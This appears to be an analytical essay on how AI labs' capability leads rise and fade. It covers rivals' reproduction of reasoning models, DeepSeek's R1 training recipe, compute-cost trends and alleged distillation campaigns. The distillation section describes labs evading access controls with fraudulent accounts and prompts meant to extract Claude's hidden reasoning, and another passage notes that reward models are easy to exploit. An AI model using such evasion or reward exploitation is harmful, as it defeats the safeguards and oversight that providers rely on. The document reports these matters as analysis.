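The first row is the least reliable, because few models from 2023 have good scores.

The margin varies a lot from day to day, mostly because of which company had released a model most recently, but the averages are steady. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, a period that includes all nine times the lead passed from one company to another, OpenAI averaged about 2 points ahead of its best rival. At the pace of progress since late 2024, 2 points is a little under two months of progress.

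Averaging works because it cancels the effect of release dates. In the example with a one-month lead, A is 3.75 points ahead for two months and then 1.25 points behind for two months. The average is 1.25 points, which is A's true lead. Someone who checked once every six months would see A's margin go from 3.75 to −1.25 and back, and might conclude that leads vanish within half a year.

*k* describes whether a lab's gap predicts its later gap. If OpenAI's average margin of 2.1 points in early 2024 had grown by 30% every half-year, it would have reached 5.9 points by early 2026. If it had halved each time, it would have fallen to 0.1. The actual figure was 2.8. Taken at face value, this suggests a *k* of about 1, which means the lead neither grows nor fades.

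Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had some lasting advantage, such as more money or chips, that kept adding to its lead while rivals eroded it. If rivals removed half the gap and the advantage added one point every six months, the gap would settle at 2 points, and *k* would be 0.5.

Unusually large gaps help to tell these explanations apart, because they should last if *k* is 1 and shrink if *k* is 0.5. There have been only two such gaps, and both shrank, which favours the lower value. GPT-4's average margin fell from 5.7 points to 2.1 in half a year. The launch of o1 opened a gap of 7.5 points in December 2024, and ten weeks later it was below 1 point. But part of any large measured gap comes from lucky timing or measurement error, and that part would disappear even if the true lead persisted.

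A firmer estimate would need many more half-years, or a finer measure of what each lab can do between releases. It would also need to measure skills separately. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, which is high but still allows splits like September's, when Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

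The steady pattern may already have ended. OpenAI trailed by 0.8 points in July and August 2026, led by 2 when Astra launched, was level in late October and trailed by 5 when Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. These scores come from different versions of the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since closed some of the gap. Even so, OpenAI's average margin for the second half of 2026 is likely to be close to zero or negative, which would be a first for any half-year since GPT-4.

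## How quickly did rivals reproduce reasoning models?

In December 2024, o1 gave OpenAI its widest lead since GPT-4, but rivals had almost caught up by late February 2025. Reasoning models are the period's clearest example of how long a new method takes to spread, because OpenAI announced the method on a known date, six other companies released their own versions in less than six months, and one of them, DeepSeek, published how it built its own.

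### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. It also published scores for a stronger model, o1, which it released on 5 December, according to *Test-time compute*, an online history of these models. All three write out their working, a long *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely.

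Two charts were probably the most useful part of OpenAI's o1 announcement for competitors. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against computation on a logarithmic scale. In one chart accuracy rises as OpenAI uses more computation for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rises as the trained model works longer on each problem. Amodei recounts that from 2020 to 2023 labs had mainly scaled up training on internet text. The charts showed competitors that they could also improve models by using more computation in these other ways.

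With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 AIME, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI let it try each problem 1,000 times and used a learned scoring function to choose among the answers.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, its training problems or the rule for giving rewards. It also hid the chain of thought and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the hope of monitoring unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. Rivals could therefore collect o1's answers but not the reasoning that produced them.

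### Six companies in less than six months

The table counts days from o1-preview and, for models that came later, from the release of the full o1.

| Date | Model | Company | Version | Days after o1-preview | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Early | 69 | – |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Early | 76 | – |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Early | 98 | 14 |
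| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Full | 130 | 46 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Full | 130 | 46 |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | Full | 158 | 74 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Full | 165 | 81 |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba | Full | 174 | 90 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Full | 194 | 110 |

o1-preview is the fair comparison for the early versions. DeepSeek (2024) said R1-Lite-Preview matched it on the AIME and on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that R1-Lite-Preview scored higher than o1-preview on both (52.5% to 44.6% on the AIME and 91.6% to 85.5% on MATH) but lower on graduate-level science, a coding test and logic puzzles. DeepSeek also reproduced one of OpenAI's two curves. Its model's AIME accuracy rose from 21% with under 1,000 tokens (short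 pieces of text) of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* tried DeepSeek's model and found it exactly level with o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics. This suggests that the model's good scores on two popular tests did not come only from tuning it to them. The poster had previously believed that Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

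Alibaba's Qwen team followed a week later with QwQ-32B-Preview. *QwQ*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), describes the model as clearly inspired by o1. DeepSeek later measured it at 50.0% on the AIME and 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had reported 44.6% and 73.3% for o1-preview, so Alibaba too had matched o1-preview in mathematics but not in science.

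Google's first attempt was an experimental model trained to write out its "thinking process", according to Google documentation quoted in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"* (Willison, 2024). A January update gained ground on o1, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, also from DeepLearning.AI. When Google added Flash Thinking to its Gemini app, it advertised the model as "currently ranked as the world's best model" in *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*. Google did not take first place on the ECI until Gemini 2.5 Pro.

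Among the full versions, when a rival first matched o1 depends on the test. DeepSeek-R1 matched it on competition mathematics on 20 January, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported similar results for Kimi k1.5 the same day. On the broader ECI, the best rival was within a point of o1 by late February, after xAI and Anthropic had released their models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March. In *QwQ-32B*, Willison (2025) quotes Alibaba's developers, who called the final version of that model comparable to DeepSeek-R1, with 32 billion parameters against R1's 671 billion.

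The lag depends just as much on the starting date. R1 came out 46 days after o1 but 130 days after OpenAI published o1's scores. Counting from the day OpenAI first showed the capability, the lag was 130 days in mathematics and 194 days on the ECI.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They first used it to build an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. A training step went as follows:

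1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. It wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and its result after that.
2. A program gave every answer a reward. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran computer code against a set of tests. A further reward of equal weight went to answers that kept the reasoning and the result in their proper places. Nothing judged the quality of the reasoning.
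3. The program compared each answer with the others in its group of 16, using the formula advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could move from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a strong effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

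This procedure is called group relative policy optimization. The usual alternative needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. This is especially hard for long reasoning, because the first model may later revise what it wrote at the start. Comparing answers with one another makes the second model unnecessary.

The starting model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. At 0.01%, the chance is about one in 600, and training has almost no correct answers to reinforce. In DeepSeek's first trials, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve on the AIME, and the researchers saw them repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve.

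R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version. Its answers also grew much longer, although training did not reward length. The researchers found that words that often mark second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000.

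### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. It also wrote poorly and was weak at general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, starting again from the same base model:

1. **Worked examples.** The researchers collected thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Training on these examples made the model easier to read but cut its AIME score to 59.0%.
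2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero procedure with an extra reward for staying in one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.
3. **A larger set of examples.** The model from stage 2 answered many more questions, and the researchers kept about 600,000 correct and readable solutions. They added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set. The score reached 78.1%.
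4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** The last stage added rewards from models that had learned to predict which answers people would find helpful or safe. R1 finished at 79.8%.

Models that predict human preferences are easy to exploit, and in one of DeepSeek's trials the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that DeepSeek could use them at all only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

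The training added after R1-Zero raised mathematics scores by less than two percentage points. It brought larger gains in programming, where the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and in everyday requests. The simplest part of the project, R1-Zero's training, had therefore reproduced OpenAI's central result.

### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek tested R1 against the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The table includes DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1. All figures except the Codeforces ratings are percentages.

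| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Easier competition mathematics | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
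| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and in programming contests, where a program can check the answer. It was well behind o1 on factual questions, probably because that kind of knowledge comes mostly from the base model. On SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, it matched o1 but was not far above DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, whose tests run slowly.

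A model can do well on an old exam because its training text included the solutions. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. On average, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12, so R1 still came close to matching o1 in mathematics, though it was slightly behind.

It is unclear whether R1 learned from o1 itself. OpenAI researchers reportedly thought that DeepSeek had used outputs from their models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text from other companies' models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not copied such examples, but that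 other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's method works without them.

DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any text from o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. Its score was far below R1's, but the improvement can't have come from o1. The result also shows that a small model can benefit from the method, though this may depend on the model having already learned a lot of mathematics.

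Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published TinyZero, which applied the R1-Zero method to a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and put the cost at under $30. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. Because Countdown is a very narrow task, TinyZero reproduced the way R1-Zero learned but not its overall ability.

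### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in documents published with the *Nature* paper. Training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Of this, $202,000 went to training R1-Zero, $82,000 to R1's own reinforcement learning, and $10,000 to preparing examples. Training R1-Zero occupied 512 chips for a little over eight days.

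The figure leaves out salaries, trials on smaller models, failed approaches and the cost of the base model, which Scientific American put at about $6 million. On that estimate, the reasoning stages and the base model together cost over $6 million, and the reasoning stages made up less than 5% of that total.

DeepSeek also needed far more hardware than these 512 chips before it could start training R1. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. He concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from the American labs'. R1's low cost is evidence that the last step was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model and a skilled research team. Amodei had guessed in January that this step was cheap, eight months before DeepSeek published the figure.

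### Two different delays

Amodei also estimated that DeepSeek was 7 to 10 months behind, but his estimate was for DeepSeek-V3, not R1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before. He judged V3 close to Sonnet's level but still behind it. The gap between their release dates is shorter, about six months, because Anthropic did not release Sonnet immediately after training it.

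Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and outsiders can't check when Anthropic trained its model. But he had little to gain from exaggerating DeepSeek's delay in that essay, since a longer delay would have made the limits seem less urgent. He also gave R1 credit, saying it "essentially replicates" o1 at a similar scale and with similar results.

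DeepSeek therefore took perhaps 7 to 10 months to approach the American standard in base models, but only four months to match the new method in mathematics. Amodei's "crossover point" would explain the difference. In his account, raising spending on reinforcement learning from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so a company with a somewhat weaker base model could catch up cheaply. This supports Patel's premise that rivals soon reproduce an advance, most strongly for advances that are cheap to copy.

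### Copying or parallel work

Four months is a short time in which to discover a method, and there are two good explanations for it.

One reason rivals reproduced reasoning models quickly is that the method was simple. *o1: A Technical Primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, described OpenAI's approach as the simplest possible way to build search into a language model. DeepSeek tried more elaborate methods and gave them up. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct. It also tried a search technique from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does. OpenAI had not told rivals which approach to use, but it had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept improving with scale, which alone was a good reason to persist with the simple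 version.

The other explanation is that several labs were already working on the same idea. DeepSeek's researchers had published their group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and the 69 days between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview would have been very little time to start from nothing. DeepSeek may even have run its Qwen2-Math experiment before o1 came out, though the wording of *DeepSeek-R1* could also mean only that the base model predates o1. In his essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other companies had found large gains from this kind of training, but he did not say when.

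Both explanations are probably partly true, and they have different consequences for leads. If followers learned from o1, they will also learn from whatever OpenAI discovers and shows publicly in the future. If they were working in parallel, the four-month gap mostly reflects how evenly matched the labs' research was, and a lab whose research sped up could leave the others behind. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone how much each explanation contributed, because they don't know when each project began.

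OpenAI's starting date is also unknown, but it was certainly earlier than September, because before the announcement OpenAI had already trained a further version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a LessWrong post about R1-Lite-Preview, complained that people treat a follower as having caught up immediately because the leader's announcement still feels recent. Any months that OpenAI spent with a working model before September add to its real lead over DeepSeek but are missing from the public record.

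### OpenAI had already moved on

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it matched OpenAI's best released model, o1, in mathematics. But OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month earlier, on 20 December 2024. Whether DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI in mathematics by late January therefore depends on whether o3 is counted before its release. When OpenAI released o3 in April, it scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the ECI.

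Rivals took at least as long to match o3 as they had to match o1. On 1 July 2025, the best model from another company was more than a point below o3 on the ECI. Grok 4 came within 0.2 points later that month, about six and a half months after OpenAI announced o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed o1 almost the same length of time after OpenAI published o1's first scores.

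## Why were followers able to catch up?

Patel suggested that talent poaching, rumour mills and reverse engineering had stopped any lab from getting far ahead. All three are forms of *spillover*, in which knowledge that one lab paid for helps its rivals. But followers also had help that didn't depend on leaks. The amount of computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, and a company with enough money can buy its way back to the frontier. This matters for Patel's argument because a rival that keeps up by spending more is little evidence of how fast knowledge spreads.

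### Falling compute requirements

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Better methods and better data reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Let *a* be the factor by which that amount falls each year, and let *c* be how many times more compute the leader has than the follower. If the follower's budget stays the same, then

lag in years = ln *c* / ln *a*

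Suppose the leader reaches a new capability with 100 units of compute and the follower has only 10, so that *c* is 10. If *a* is 3, the same capability takes 33 units after one year and 11 after two, and the follower can reach it after 2.1 years. If *a* is 10, the follower waits one year. Gaps of this size are realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

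Nobody knows *a* precisely. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper, gives a range of 3 to 60 based on earlier studies. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models and finds that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. The highest figures, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing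 model's capabilities falls, which is the relevant measure for a follower. The 60 in the title comes from one way of weighting the data, and the author expected about 20 for the following year.

| *a* | Where the figure comes from | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 4.9 years |
| 3 | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 2.1 years |
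| 3.5 | Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | 1.8 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 9 months |
| 60 | High end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 7 months |

The review *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a figure of 3.2 a year, which other researchers derived from the falling price of running open-weight models. According to the review, this figure rests on only two benchmarks and a few models over a short period.

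Soon after R1 came out, Amodei told ChinaTalk that costs had been falling about fourfold a year. He also said that an American lead over China of more than two years wasn't feasible. If costs fall fourfold a year, the leader would need 16 times the follower's compute to stay two years ahead.

### Why real lags are shorter

Most followers have caught up sooner than the middle of the table implies. Chinese models have averaged seven months behind American ones. Open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only four months behind only if *a* were 1,000.

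Followers catch up partly because their budgets grow too. If the follower's compute rises by a factor *g* each year, the lag becomes ln *c* / (ln *a* + ln *g*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. A follower whose compute grew just as fast, but was always a tenth of the leader's, would be 10 months behind if *a* is 3 and 7 months behind if *a* is 10. If it had a third of the leader's compute and *a* was 10, it would be less than four months behind. Falling costs and rising budgets alone could therefore explain the typical lags if *a* is high or the gap in compute is modest.

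DeepSeek-R1 is harder to explain by falling costs alone. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses, much less confidently, that o1 took ten times as many. Even with *a* at 10 and fivefold growth in budgets, closing that gap should have taken DeepSeek seven months. R1 matched o1 in mathematics 130 days after OpenAI published o1's first scores. Unless OpenAI had o1 well before it published those scores, DeepSeek probably also benefited from something besides falling costs.

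The formula also helps explain why labs with similar budgets stay close. From 2024 to mid-2026, OpenAI led its best rival by a little under two months on average. With fixed budgets, a 20% advantage in compute would produce a two-month lead if *a* is 3, and a 50% advantage would do so if *a* is 10. Rivals with slightly smaller budgets than OpenAI's therefore didn't need any of its secrets to stay that close.

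### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Falling costs let followers reach old capabilities, but don't by themselves bring them closer to the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect* from a *performance effect*. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the lab with the largest budget, gets more performance for the same money.

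In the example where *a* is 10, the follower's 10 units can do after one year what took the leader 100. But by then the leader's 100 units can do what used to take 1,000, so the follower stays one year behind. On a scale such as the ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, the gap in points also stays the same. In the terms used earlier, *k* is 1.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. They add that if performance has a ceiling, followers catch up because the leader can't improve past it. Handwritten-digit recognition, for example, reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly mattered. The gap grows if the leader raises its spending faster than others do or keeps its discoveries to itself. Similarly, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models efficiency gains as benefiting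 every developer, but acknowledges that poorer developers could catch up much more slowly if companies kept those gains secret.

Some improvements also help richer labs more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a very small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. If that pattern holds for large models, *a* is lower for a follower than for the leader, and the lags in the table are too short. But it may not hold, because the experiments were tiny by current standards.

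Falling costs can't put a follower in front, so they can't explain how Anthropic and Google took first place from OpenAI. To take the lead, a lab needs better ideas, more compute or a well-timed release.

### Papers, people and proof that it works

Knowledge used to spread most easily through publication. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

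DeepSeek and other open-weight developers have since made it possible again for followers to catch up by using published work. Any lab can read about DeepSeek's group-comparison method, and anyone can start from a model such as Alibaba's Qwen, as the TinyZero researchers did. But Epoch AI points out that the richest labs can copy the poorer ones just as easily, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

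Researchers also leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French lab Mistral, while high pay draws others towards the leaders. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even the largest companies lose researchers. In August 2026, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described an exodus of top AI researchers from Google, including its chief scientist.

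People are valuable partly because they know things that can't be learned from a finished model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be much harder because its makers had built it for their own computers and setup.

A rival can also learn something from seeing a product work. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners soon broke once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. In his best example, from biology, Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but it released only a broad outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%. The team published its work on the same day that DeepMind published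 the details, so it can't have relied on them.

Ho also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days between o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turning a working method into a product. A lab that knows the method still needs to train a new model, which Ho supposes might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

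Several findings suggest that these forms of spillover are substantial but incomplete. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found across the field includes whatever most developers learned, by any route. They also found large remaining differences between companies. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from the same compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Their sample ends in March 2025 and most of it predates reasoning models, so it provides little evidence of how quickly reasoning methods spread.

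MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute for experiments than for training their final models, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that they can't simply copy what the leaders have learned, because then they wouldn't need so many experiments.

### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab writes many questions, collects the stronger model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the rest. Each training example shows the student a good solution, whereas a model that learns by reinforcement has to find one through trial and error. The stronger model can also grade the student's own attempts.

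Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's ability, but a very small model gains less of it.

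Estimates of how much compute distillation saves a follower are rough. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. Overall, Epoch AI thinks distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

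Even a partial saving would shorten the lag considerably. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of 5, a tenfold gap in compute becomes a twofold gap. With *a* at 10 and a fixed budget, the lag falls from a year to less than four months. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the models used to estimate *a* had learned from stronger models, so the formula already includes part of the saving.

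The student also tends to inherit the teacher's strengths unevenly. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full versions on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of work probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began raising the issue privately with US officials soon after R1's release. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new methods of getting around its defences, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the memo (Taipei Times, 2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI as also claiming that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and disguised their access by going through other companies' services.

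Anthropic published more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column below roughly converts exchanges to tokens, using the 10,000 tokens per exchange suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
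|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, reasoning, control of computers | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion |

On these figures, MiniMax collected about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek itself collected little text, probably too little to account for most of its progress.

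Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab that distils can therefore start using a rival's new model within a day of its release.

OpenAI and other companies had hidden their models' reasoning partly to prevent distillation, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that hiding it makes distillation much harder. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

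In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. The technology analyst Tian Feng replied in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that labs used fake accounts to access a service Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

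The US government took the companies' side in September. Three security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the newer name of Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy. Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

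The evidence that labs copied on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic can see its own traffic and says some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence about how much the copying helped is much weaker. Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement, and it has long supported the chip restrictions that this claim would help justify. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

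Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is evidence that distillation played a smaller role. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation could have contributed only a little to a model this strong, and credits Moonshot's work on data, design and training tasks.

The behaviour of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggests that insiders thought distillation was useful. In 2023, its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

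Nearly all these accusations concern Chinese labs, which have never led the ECI. Distillation may help explain why they stayed within months of the leaders, but it does little to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept passing one another. It also works only on models that outsiders can use, so a lab could prevent it by keeping its best model private.

### Shared suppliers and investors

Frontier labs buy many of their inputs from the same companies, and sometimes from each other. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and by Google, one of its main rivals. Anthropic has also agreed to obtain computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI. When a chip designer improves its product, every customer benefits. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of AI hardware per dollar doubles about every two years. If *c* measures money rather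 than computation, this shortens the one-year lag at *a* = 10 to about ten and a half months.

Specialist companies also sell training data, such as expert answers and practice tasks. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big AI labs. A supplier that learns to write good programming tasks for one lab can sell similar ones to another. The contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how much know-how spreads this way. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent fall in compute requirements, which would make these suppliers more important than their revenue suggests.

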